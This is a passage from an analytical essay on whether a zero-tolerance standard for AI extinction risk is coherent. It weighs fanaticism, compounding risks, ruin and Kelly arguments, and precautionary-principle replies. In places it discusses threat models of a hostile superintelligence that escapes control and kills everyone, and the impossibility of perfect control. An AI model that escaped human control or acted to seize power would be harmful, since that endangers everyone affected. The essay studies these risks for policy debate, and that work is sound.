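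Giving absolute priority to any reduction in the chance of extinction would also override all our other aims. Huemer makes this point about art, using Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. If Parfit is right and any chance of a new masterpiece takes priority, then all charitable money should go to training artists. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, so there would always be another student to fund before the poor could receive anything. By the same reasoning, all spare money would go to preventing extinction, and a hospice would get nothing unless it made humanity less likely to die out.

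Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* or *reckless* if tiny probabilities of vast stakes can determine its verdicts. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how easily this happens. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, so you accept, and the devil keeps offering tickets for ten times as many years with a probability only 0.1% lower. After accepting 50,000 trades, you die that night holding a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that had less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

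Each trade looked sensible, but together they led to a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. On a *reckless* theory, the last ticket, or one with a large enough prize, really is better than the first. On a *timid* theory, one of the trades is a mistake, because no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They show that the same three options arise for losses, where a reckless person would choose a great deal of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of enough additional suffering.

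The expected-deaths argument avoids fanaticism as long as it counts only people alive today, because their number limits how many deaths are possible. A 10<sup>-30</sup> probability of eight billion deaths gives 8 × 10<sup>-21</sup> expected deaths, which even a tiny benefit would outweigh. Fanaticism becomes a problem if the argument also counts an unlimited future population or puts survival ahead of everything else.

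One practical danger of putting humanity's survival first is blackmail. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to use magic to give you an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. The stranger could instead threaten to destroy humanity unless you hand it over. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a person who puts survival first has to comply unless refusing is at least as safe. Nobody can tell which choice is safer at probabilities this small, so the decision would rest on guesses about events that no one has any evidence for.

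The natural way to avoid this problem is to ignore very small probabilities, an approach the philosopher Petra Kosonen calls probability discounting in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Beckstead and Thomas explain a flaw in this rule, which is that its answer can depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A 10% risk of extinction consists of a huge number of detailed scenarios, each with its own date, place and sequence of events. If each scenario falls below the cut-off, someone applying the rule carelessly would ignore the entire 10%. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version that ranks outcomes from worst to best and sets aside only the extreme ends, which it uses just to break ties. That version would still count a 10% risk in full if the cut-off were one in a billion.

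Even the better version is timid, and Beckstead and Thomas think timidity has serious problems. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An improved machine works in the same cases and usually saves 10,000 people, but one time in a hundred it saves only 999. It is clearly better. When the next machine works, it usually saves 100,000 people and otherwise saves 998, which is better again. After 1,000 improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory on which no number of extra lives can make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% has to reject at least one of these improvements.

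So recklessness and timidity both have uncomfortable implications, and it would be unfair to treat fanaticism as a problem only for opponents of AI. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that even longtermism survives when people treat very small probabilities as zero. Opponents of AI usually don't rely on tiny probabilities either, because they worry about a 10% or a 1% chance of AI-caused extinction, so the charge of fanaticism applies to those who would still stop AI if the chance were 10<sup>-30</sup>.

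### What it would take to reach zero

| Argument | Limit it supports | Extra premise needed for zero | Cost of that premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | Very low, and lower still with future people | AI has no benefits, or extinction is infinitely bad | The first is false; the second leads to fanaticism |
| Consent | Whatever the people at risk agree to | Each person may veto any risk, however small, and somebody will | Forbids most large projects |
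| Absolute ban | Depends on the chosen threshold | The ban covers unintended deaths and every nonzero chance of them | Forbids almost every action |
| Priority of survival | No increase in total extinction risk | Lowering other extinction risks does not count in AI's favour | Could leave humanity in greater danger |

The veto is probably the most attractive of these premises, because it reflects a strong feeling people have about their own lives. But it does not imply that extinction risk is wrong in itself. If all eight billion people agreed to a 10% risk, they would be foolish, but the veto would not rule it out.

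Huemer suggests giving up infinite weights. If violating a moral rule for certain counts against an act with a large but finite weight *W*, then violating it with probability *p* counts against the act with weight *p* × *W*. Any chance of extinction is therefore a reason not to act, but the reason gets weaker as the chance gets smaller. A company that imposes a 10% risk on everyone would need a justification that is hard to imagine. At one in a million, it would still have to explain what could be worth 8,000 expected deaths. At 10<sup>-30</sup>, almost any benefit would justify the risk.

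## Do repeated small risks add up to certain extinction?

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction looks much worse if people are going to take it a million times. Some opponents of AI argue that no such risk is small enough to accept, because whoever accepts one will accept others, and eventually one of them will lead to extinction. This is true if people keep taking a risk that stays the same size, but not if the risks shrink fast enough or people stop taking them.

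### How small risks compound

Suppose that each release of a new model has a probability *p* of causing extinction, independently of the other releases. The chance of surviving one release is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that humanity dies out by the *n*th release is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Häggström uses this reasoning to warn against applying a limit such as Aaronson's 2% to one model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He says extinction would become more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. By the formula, the chance of extinction is 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35. Five companies that each released four models a year would reach 35 releases in under two years.

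Smaller risks take longer to build up. If people take a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction 10,000 times, the chance of extinction is about 63%. Adding the risks overstates this as 100% because it counts some disasters twice, and humanity can only die out once. Martin Hellman, an engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, makes the same correction for nuclear war in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), where he calculates that a risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over 100 years. Adding works well while the total is small. A hundred releases at one in 10,000 each, the limit Joseph Miller would accept for a new GPT model, come to almost exactly 1%.

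Researchers also use the formula in reverse, to turn a forecast for a long period into a yearly risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this with forecasts of extinction from engineered pandemics. Assuming that the risk is constant during the dangerous period, the paper calculates a yearly risk of 0.00016% from the forecasts of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and 0.02286% from those of domain experts. If the yearly rate implied by Evan Hubinger's forecast of 10% within a decade lasted for a century, the total risk would be 65%, but the forecast gives no reason to think the rate would last that long.

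The formula also depends on the risks being independent. A researcher might give an estimate of 2% because she is unsure whether this kind of AI is deadly at all. She thinks there is a 2% chance that the first release will kill everyone and a 98% chance that no release ever will. The total risk from thirty-five releases is then still 2%. Estimates of AI risk are degrees of belief, so part of them probably reflects this kind of doubt. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* makes a related objection to arguments like Hellman's, that probabilities in human affairs depend on one another. For example, a near miss could frighten governments into being more careful.

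However, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which deals with the safety of space habitats, applies a standard statistical rule to this problem. After *E* trials without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the risk per trial is about 3/*E*. After 35 harmless model releases, that limit is 8.6% per release. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless releases. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, whereas developers keep making their models more capable.

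### Ruin and the "one-off" risk

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases a rule for governments on the mathematics of repeated risk. The paper is about genetically modified crops, but its examples of what the rule should prevent include human extinction. It treats both as risks of *ruin*, a loss that allows no recovery and no further choices.

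A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it has to stop playing. Mathematicians therefore call zero an *absorbing barrier* in such a game. A gamble with good average results can still be a bad one to repeat, because going broke once rules out any later winnings.

A developer might accept all this and still want to take a one-in-10,000 risk just once. Taleb and colleagues reply that if the "one-off" risk is reasonable today, another one will be reasonable tomorrow. Whoever accepts it has in effect adopted a policy of accepting such risks, which brings the probability of ruin ever closer to 100%. So they want decision-makers to treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". Past survival doesn't reassure them either, since surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safe.

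Hellman made much the same argument during the Cold War. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman imagines someone who plays Russian roulette once a day with a 600-chambered revolver. The player has only a 5% chance of dying in the first month and may live for years, but can't survive indefinitely. Hellman thought that every small war, false alarm and stray missile similarly risked nuclear war, and that over a century nuclear war was "virtually inevitable", even if the arsenals were halved.

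The arithmetic supports "virtually inevitable" only if the yearly risk is high. A 99% chance of nuclear war within a century requires a yearly risk of about 4.5%. At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the roughly 40 years since Hellman wrote was about 16%. The absence of a war is some evidence that the yearly risk is lower, though it doesn't refute him.

An inevitable extinction may still be very far off. At an annual risk of one in 100 million, the looser end of Stuart Russell's range, the chance of extinction reaches one half after 69 million years, slightly longer than the time since the dinosaurs died out. It would be absurd to treat this as equivalent to a disaster in the 2030s. For most people, the risk that matters is the total over the years they care about.

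### "Draw the line now"

*On extinction risk over time and AI* applies the repetition argument to decision-makers. Someone open to risking extinction for a good enough reason might have agreed to the first nuclear test, when physicists were not yet certain it wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere, and to a particle accelerator that could conceivably have created a black hole. There will be more such proposals, each with attractive benefits. Accepting them "time and time again" makes extinction almost certain, so at some point humanity has to refuse.

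The author argues that people have to refuse the risk now, because the case for waiting will be just as good later and they will keep putting off refusal. A person who plays Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round has about one chance in 83 million of surviving, and raising the prize to a billion doesn't improve the odds. The author allows two exceptions, for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction.

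This argument assumes that a good reason for taking the first risk is an equally good reason for taking the hundredth, but it need not be. A family can spend $5,000 of its savings on a holiday without committing itself to spending another $5,000 every time somebody suggests one, because it has less money left after the first. In the same way, a government could accept AI releases until their combined risk reached 1% and then stop. It would have a reason to refuse the next release even if that release had the same risks and benefits as the first.

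The author could answer that governments and companies don't behave like careful families. This is partly right. Anthropic's critics already accuse it of dropping earlier promises to slow down, and a limit that applies only after ten more profitable releases will have powerful opponents by then. But a limit set today has the same weakness, because next year's government can change it. The argument is a good reason to be suspicious of promises to stop later, but it doesn't show that only a limit of zero can hold.

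### When the risks shrink

A risk that recurs for ever doesn't always make extinction certain. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) works out the conditions under which anything, from a computer file to a civilisation, can last for ever. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving for ever is zero. But if the risks shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and none of them is 100%, that chance is above zero.

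Suppose the first release has a 1% risk of causing extinction and the risk halves with each later release, to 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. These risks add up to 2%, but adding them slightly overstates the total, so the chance of extinction over an infinite number of releases is just under 2%. Eubanks converts such a series into a number of "years at risk" at the starting level. If the risk halves every year, that number is two, so living with that risk forever is about as dangerous as living for two years at a constant 1% annual risk.

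Making each release safer than the last does not always prevent eventual extinction. If successive releases carry extinction risks of 1%, a half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1% and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and extinction is eventually certain. However, it would take nearly 10<sup>30</sup> releases for the chance of extinction to reach one half.

Keeping spare copies can make the risk of losing everything fall fast enough to leave a chance of surviving for ever. Eubanks imagines storing data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. The owner adds one drive every year and replaces those that fail. Since all the drives become less likely to fail in the same year, the data have a 29% chance of surviving for ever. But if a single event, such as a giant comet impact, has even a tiny constant chance of destroying every drive at once, that chance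 falls to zero. Settlements on other planets might serve as humanity's spare copies, but they would help less against a hostile superintelligence that could follow people there than against comets.

Whether the risks from AI will shrink is a separate question, and growing capabilities may currently be raising them. If the first model carried a 1% risk of extinction and the risk doubled with each new model, extinction would be more likely than not by the sixth model.

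Safety research could reverse the trend. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of economic growth, humanity can pass through a dangerous period and then become safe. A commenter on the forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks this result depends mostly on the assumptions that safety research reduces risk exponentially and that it does so fast enough. For example, a risk that starts at 1% and halves with each release would fall to about one in 50,000 by the tenth. Nobody can currently measure AI risk well enough to check whether it is falling that fast.

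### One more draw, or the last one?

A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* rejects the comparison with repeated Russian roulette. The commenter argues that building superintelligence successfully is "not just another draw out of the extinction urn", because success promises lasting safety with no further draws. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly says that superintelligence would be dangerous to create but could afterwards reduce most other risks, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology.

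If this is right, taking a large risk once can be better than taking a small one often. The table compares a single 10% risk with four of the patterns above.

| Risk per release | Total after 35 releases | Total after 10,000 releases | Total if releases never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every time | 51% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 every time | 0.3% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, then a half, a third, a quarter of 1% … | 4% | 9% | 100% |
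| 1%, then 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% … | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% once, then zero | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The bottom row is still a terrible gamble, since the commenter's point shows that extinction isn't certain but leaves the 10% unchanged. The commenter in fact favours working towards a global pause of several decades, because extinction from other causes seems very unlikely for now.

Roman Yampolskiy thinks the repeated risks begin when superintelligence arrives. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared controlling it to building a "perpetual safety machine", which could never fail, no matter how advanced the AI became or who misused or hacked it. He had earlier made the same comparison on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*) when asked about the next hundred years. He considers such a machine impossible, like a perpetual motion machine,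 so he demands a permanent ban rather than a pause. The idea goes back at least to *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), where he argues that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to prevent all of them, a level of performance he calls unachievable.

The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but no known law stops the chance of a failure from falling every year, and Eubanks shows mathematically that an endless series of dangerous years can be survivable. Yampolskiy's case also requires a mistake to be fatal, and he has a serious argument that it would be. He told The Great Simplification that people have never managed to make one another safe, but that a group can restrain a dangerous individual because humans are roughly equal in power. Nobody could restrain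 a superintelligence that way. His case is therefore strong against a system whose failure rate levels off above zero. A superintelligence with the goal of avoiding mistakes might get steadily better at it, but developers don't know how to ensure that it would have that goal.

Building a perfectly safe superintelligence would not by itself end the repeated risk, because a second company could build an unsafe one the following year. Governments or the first superintelligence would have to permanently stop everyone else from taking that risk, and anyone who promises lasting safety should explain who will do this.

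### The infinite-harm argument

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts for ever, so they count its harm as infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and they call the possible gains "necessarily finite". By this reasoning, no benefit could justify even the smallest chance of extinction.

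This leads to the same paralysis as an absolute ban with infinite weight. Releasing a slightly risky model, banning it and doing nothing all have an infinite expected loss, because each leaves some chance of extinction, if only from a war or an asteroid strike. A government could break the tie by choosing the option with the lowest total probability of extinction. It would then be following the no-increase claim, which allows any AI that makes extinction less likely overall.

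The assumption that gains are finite is no safer. A cure for malaria would help every later generation, so if harms pile up over an endless future, the benefits do too. The government would then have to subtract one infinity from another, which has no definite answer. Taleb and colleagues note that an uncertain chance of infinite harm leaves a problem "ill-defined mathematically". They intend this as a criticism of people who estimate risks from past data, but it applies equally to their own multiplication. They also don't always follow that multiplication. For dangers that cannot spread through a whole system, which they exclude from their principle, they call an increase in the probability of ruin from 10<sup>-40</sup> to 10<sup>-30</sup> "not quite worrisome". If the harm were infinite, the expected harm would be infinite at either probability.

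Extinction takes away the future that people would otherwise have had, which need not be infinite. If other causes gave humanity a constant one-in-10,000 chance of dying out each year, its average remaining lifetime would be 10,000 years. At today's population, AI that killed everyone now would destroy about 80 trillion years of human life, an enormous but finite loss. The expected loss is infinite only if all the other risks would keep falling in a future without AI. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the claim that small risks always add up to certain ruin.

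Taleb and colleagues could reply that life has survived for billions of years, which suggests that natural risks to the whole planet are practically zero, and that people can choose to stop creating new risks. This makes a very long future possible but doesn't make an infinite one likely, because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

They also claim, more modestly, that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. Anyone who cares about future generations can agree, because the survivors of a disaster that killed 800 million people could have descendants. But this claim, like counting future people in the expected deaths, lowers the threshold without bringing it to zero.

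### Why favourable bets should not stake everything

The gambling version of the ruin argument doesn't involve infinite harm. Suppose you have $1,000 and a coin that lands heads three times in four. If it lands heads, you win the amount you bet, and otherwise you lose it. If you bet everything on each of ten tosses, your average result is about $57,700, the highest of any strategy. But you have a 94% chance of ending with nothing, and the average comes entirely from the 6% of cases in which you become a millionaire.

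The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run by staking a fixed share of what you have on each bet. For an even-money bet, that share is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is one half here. You then have a better than even chance of finishing with at least $6,400, and you can never go broke.

In his 2023 essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, the blogger Scott Alexander applied this to technology. He compared ten gambles on technologies like nuclear power with ten on technologies like AI, each with a 50% chance of going well. After the nuclear-type gambles, some people have probably died in accidents, but everyone else is safer and richer. After the AI-type gambles, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone is dead. A society can survive many failures of the first kind and learn from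 them, but gambling on a technology that could kill everyone is like betting the whole bankroll.

The argument's force comes largely from the 50% risk assigned to each gamble. If each of the ten gambles had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be about one in 100,000. Research on weak models also consists of many small bets, and developers learn from each before making the next. That objection does not extend to a model capable of killing everyone, because such a model puts everyone's life at risk however small the project that built it.

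Taken strictly, the Kelly criterion is as absolute as the infinite-harm argument. It is equivalent to valuing money by its logarithm, which approaches minus infinity as the money runs out. A gambler who is 99.9999% sure of winning should still hold back two millionths of the money. This is sensible in a casino, where the money held back is safe, but humanity can't keep anything out of a bet that risks extinction. When every choice, including a ban on AI, has some chance of losing everything, they all have an expected value of minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them. Alexander doesn't apply the rule that strictly. He accepts that every technology has some chance of destroying the world and wants people to be far more reluctant to take this kind of bet than other good ones.

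### A limit on the total

The ruin argument is right that nobody should judge an extinction risk as if it were the only one. That supports a shared limit on the total risk from all developers over some period. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* shows how to convert such a limit into a yearly one. Its design example for space habitats is a 99% chance of getting through a century, which requires a yearly risk below about one in 10,000. If humanity adopted the same target for AI and expected 35 releases in the century, each could have a risk of about one in 3,500. If it expected 3,500 releases, the risk from each would have to be a hundred times lower, so a developer can't work out its share without knowing what its competitors will do.

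A limit of this kind can rule out any further risk even though the limit itself is above zero. Once earlier releases have used up the 1%, the next one has to wait, even if its own risk is one in a million and its benefits are large. A campaigner who believes AI companies have already used up whatever risk the public would tolerate can therefore consistently oppose any additional risk.

How strict a limit is depends on the period it covers. The Strategist argues that people owe future generations roughly equal chances of survival, and that this duty doesn't require the complete absence of risk. But if the risk is 1% in every century, the chance that humanity is still alive falls below one half after 69 centuries, so later generations are less likely to exist. A fixed total for all time avoids this, but it has to be divided among everyone who will ever want to use it. An equal share of a 1%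 total over the next million years is one in 100 million per year, which is Russell's looser limit, and if the future has no end, an equal share is zero.

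## How do proponents answer the point that every action carries some risk?

Nobody can stay within a limit of zero, unlike a limit of one in 100 million per year. Häggström's guess that crossing a street has a greater than 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of setting off a global catastrophe is less silly than it sounds, because a pedestrian who makes a driver brake changes, very slightly, who meets whom. In Sarajevo in 1914, a wrong turn and a chance meeting put an archduke in front of his assassin, and the First World War followed.

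The objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. Careful reasoners don't give any claim about the physical world a probability of exactly zero, because they could then never change their minds. The standard rule for updating a belief multiplies its earlier probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. It is extremely unlikely that a walk to the shops will end humanity, but it isn't logically impossible. A rule against any nonzero chance of extinction would therefore forbid both taking the walk and staying at home.

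The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument against the strong form of the precautionary principle. Under that rule, anyone whose activity might be risky must show that it is safe, and regulators must act even if they can't show that significant harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the rule because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the rule forbids every option. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument, gives the example of a cautious country that might reject nuclear power and burn more coal instead. Sunstein thinks people miss the problem because they look at one danger at a time, feel losses more than equal gains, trust nature too much and overlook the side effects of regulation.

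The philosopher Neil Manson reached a similar conclusion in 2002 by breaking precautionary principles into parts. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson found three: a damage condition (what harm might happen), a knowledge condition (how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm) and a remedy. What Manson calls the "catastrophe principle" requires people to stop an activity if, for all anyone knows, it could cause a catastrophe, which is very close to the exact-zero claim.

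Manson adapts an objection to Pascal's wager, which is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves. Manson argues that, for all anyone knows, the precaution will itself cause a catastrophe.

In defense of ordinary precaution, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* objects that Sunstein assumes both that any risk at all triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are usually about equally dangerous. Most real versions apply only to severe harms, and past cases suggest that the dangers are usually unequal. This reply doesn't support literal zero tolerance for extinction, which singles out a severe harm but applies at any probability of it, however unequal the dangers of acting and not acting are.

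Supporters of a zero-probability standard therefore need to explain why it should stop an AI company but not a pedestrian crossing the street. They have at least six replies.

### "Zero" means too small to matter

Campaigners can reply that "zero" here means a risk small enough to ignore. A mechanic who says there is no chance of the brakes failing isn't claiming a probability of exactly zero either, and nobody would call that a lie. Häggström takes roughly this view, since he would ignore a risk of 10<sup>-30</sup> and set the limit for acceptable risk somewhere above that.

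The philosopher Huw Price, who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. To put a number on this, he uses aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per ten million flights. He suggests this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

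It is crude. If a serious accident kills 200 people, an extinction risk of about one in 400 trillion would match the expected deaths from one flight. Price's own rule therefore implies a limit far below his upper bound. He also doesn't say whether the bound applies to each model, each year or all of AI development.

Still, this reply passes the test, because it allows the pedestrian to cross but forbids a company to proceed with a 1% chance of killing everyone. It would also permit a superintelligence whose risk was small enough, which a literal zero threshold never would, so it is zero tolerance in name only. Campaigners lose little by admitting this as long as they believe the present risk is high. But they then have to say what level of risk is small enough, and whether a company may keep ignoring such risks when they add up.

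### The rule covers only threats of global ruin

Taleb and colleagues keep the absolute prohibition but apply it only to the very few risks that meet two conditions. The harm must be able to spread through a whole system, and a single event must be able to outweigh all the others combined. Wealth illustrates the second condition, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people, whereas nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. They want people to avoid risks that meet both conditions "at all costs".

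They exempt small-scale nuclear power, because a meltdown is terrible but local. They also exempt vaccines and limited use of antibiotics. They do not exempt genetically modified crops, because these can crossbreed with wild plants, after which nobody can recall them.

They answer the road-crossing objection by pointing out that people don't cross blindfolded, and that one pedestrian's death doesn't cause other people to die and may even make them more careful. They call it "an inappropriate ego trip" to equate a risk to one's own life with a risk to civilisation. In *Risky Business*, an essay co-written by one of the paper's authors, Read and Burnham similarly argue that the worst that can happen to someone crossing a road is getting run over.

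This is a good answer to the usual form of the objection, where the danger is a pedestrian's death, but not to Häggström's, where it is a world war. Taleb and colleagues come closer to answering him when they discuss whether scratching one's nose might end life on Earth, as a butterfly's wings supposedly cause a hurricane. They argue that some risks are "practically of probability zero", because large systems usually absorb small disturbances and the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years.

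But a record without an extinction can't establish a probability as low as 10<sup>-30</sup>. Suppose five billion people have crossed a street twice a day since 1945. That makes about 300 trillion crossings without an extinction. By the same statistical rule that applies to harmless model releases, the risk per crossing is below about one in 100 trillion. That limit is still ten thousand trillion times Häggström's figure. Three billion years of natural variation are also a poor guide to a world with nuclear weapons, and Taleb and colleagues themselves stress that people have connected the world in ways that let shocks travel further. Calling a risk "practically" zero means treating it as negligible, which again requires a threshold.

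Their discussion of the Loch Ness monster has a similar gap. Some critics argue that anyone who takes precautions without evidence should act as if the monster existed. Taleb and colleagues answer that it could only harm people at Loch Ness. This answer would not work against a claim that a new radio telescope will provoke hostile aliens into destroying the Earth. That harm would be global and irreversible, so the only reason to dismiss the claim is that it is implausible.

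Other defenders of precaution add a test of plausibility. Read and Burnham ask for "a sane possibility" of catastrophe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Gardiner considers only "realistic" outcomes, and David Resnik requires scientific arguments for a threat, based on criteria such as precedent, analogy and coherence. For Resnik, a threat can be plausible even if scientists think it will almost certainly never materialise.

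Proponents can distinguish AI from everyday risks such as crossing the street. They have a detailed account of how a superintelligence might kill everyone, and many specialists take it seriously, while no comparable group of experts is worried about street crossing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that the alarm among leading experts is enough to meet the Rio Declaration's test of "threats of serious or irreversible damage", which the 1992 UN environment conference adopted as a trigger for precaution.

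Proponents have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to trigger the precautionary principle. If a slight indication is enough, the principle also covers far-fetched scenarios involving aliens. Turner and Hartzell point out that requiring too much evidence is also self-defeating, because the principle would then no longer apply when evidence is scarce, which is when people wanted to use it. The boundary between local and global harm is also a matter of judgement. Taleb and colleagues exempt small amounts of nuclear energy, while Read and Burnham list "possibly nuclear power" among the activities that the principle could stop. Campaigners who adopt the rule for superintelligence also have to accept a ban on genetically modified maize or explain why it should be treated differently.

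This reply can still fairly be called zero tolerance, because once a threat of ruin counts as credible, its probability no longer matters and no benefit can outweigh it. The rule permits vaccines, crossing the street, and any AI with no credible route to a global disaster.

### The rule covers only avoidable risks that people impose on others for gain

A mountaineer may take risks that a company may not impose on its neighbours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two philosophers who build on this difference between taking a risk and imposing one. Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up costs and benefits without asking who receives them and who agreed to the danger. Simon Caney argues that the people who profit from risking catastrophic climate change are mostly not the ones who would suffer from it. He holds that if a serious violation of people's rights is plausible, and others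 can avoid it without risking their own rights, they must act as if the violation were certain, however unlikely it is.

Proponents answer that a few companies profit from AI while eight billion people bear the risk. They distinguish this from natural risks such as a comet impact, for which no one is to blame.

But Caney's point about imposing risks for gain doesn't excuse a pedestrian who goes out to buy milk. She could have stayed at home, she gains from the trip, and everyone else bears the minute risk that it will lead to a world war. Caney could permit the trip because that danger isn't plausible, but the verdict would then depend on plausibility rather than on whether she imposes a risk for gain.

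Judging a risk by who gains also gives odd results. If a charity built a superintelligence to cure malaria and lost control of it, it would kill just as many people as a company would. If AI cured diseases everywhere, the people at risk would benefit too, unlike most of Caney's climate victims, and the dispute would then be about whether they had agreed to the gamble. "Avoidable" is just as hard to apply, because a company that expects a rival to build the same system next year will say that the risk is coming anyway. Häggström lists this thinking among the likely motives of AI companies' leaders, but comments that explaining their conduct doesn't excuse it.

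Taken literally, this reply would forbid any risk that people impose on others, while leaving them free to risk their own lives and ignore natural dangers. That would rule out most trips to the shops, which put other people at some risk. The reply works better as an explanation of why a risk created by a company angers people more than the risk from a comet.

### The rule forbids only increases in total risk

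This is the no-increase claim, which *On extinction risk over time and AI* also adopts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall similarly holds that when regulators take a precaution against one harm, it should not raise the overall level of threat.

This answers the example of the pedestrian. Crossing the street could as easily prevent a war as start one, just as a different turn in Sarajevo could have saved the archduke, so nobody has any reason to think that staying at home is safer. The same answer greatly weakens Manson's objection. If an action and its opposite seem equally likely to cause some unforeseen catastrophe, a decision-maker can set those possibilities aside and compare the dangers for which there is evidence.

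No one can prove that the unforeseen dangers balance exactly, so the rule has to forbid only increases in risk that someone has reason to expect. It can fairly be called zero tolerance for *added* risk, and it always leaves at least one option open, because some option will always have the lowest expected total risk.

Some campaigners may dislike that a net-risk standard would let a company release a superintelligence with a 1% chance of killing everyone if the system removed two percentage points of extinction risk from other causes. A standard of literally zero risk would forbid that release, and so would Taleb and colleagues' rule.

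The post also makes an exception for fates worse than extinction, such as a Chinese government using AI to impose a permanent version of Orwell's *1984* on the world. A company that wants to race could cite this exception to justify doing so. The exception applies only if such a fate is "sufficiently likely", which brings back a probability threshold that nobody has set. It is even harder to estimate how much danger humanity would face without the new AI, including any danger from the ban itself.

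### The burden of proof is on the developer

Some proponents argue that developers must first prove their systems safe, so objectors don't need to say how likely extinction is. According to Sunstein, a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, apply this idea to AI companies and cite the precautionary principle's call for positive proof of safety before deployment. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes the October 2025 statement to mean that developers should not build superintelligence until they can make a strong case for it.

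The proponents' best argument is that conclusive evidence would come too late. In the climate negotiations of the 1990s, small island states said they could not wait for such evidence because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes them because AI presents the same difficulty. Only human extinction would conclusively prove that an AI system can cause it.

Price also argues, drawing partly on the philosopher Heather Douglas, that the evidence we require should depend on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a warning of extinction would be far worse than wrongly heeding it, so Price wants very strong evidence from anyone who dismisses it. This is a convincing argument for taking the warning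 seriously, but it doesn't support a ban, because an emergency room responds to a possible heart attack with tests and needs better evidence before it operates.

This reply only partly avoids numbers, because someone still has to set the standard of proof. Taleb and colleagues ask for "scientific near-certainty", a very high standard that still leaves some risk. A regulator who accepts near-certainty therefore accepts a nonzero chance of extinction, even if nobody specifies the number.

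The rule also needs a condition for when it applies. Otherwise even a pedestrian would have to prove that her walk is safe, which she can't do. The Wingspread statement applies it to any threat of harm to health or the environment. Turner and Hartzell question whether that would include using a little weed killer in a kitchen garden. They also note that every precaution imposes some burden, even if the precaution is not to act, and that the Wingspread wording leaves open who should bear it.

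Requiring developers to prove that a superintelligence is safe before they build it amounts to zero tolerance only if the proof must be conclusive. Otherwise, they could build it once they had good enough evidence, and the dispute would be over who judges that evidence.

### Nobody can prove safety, so nobody should build

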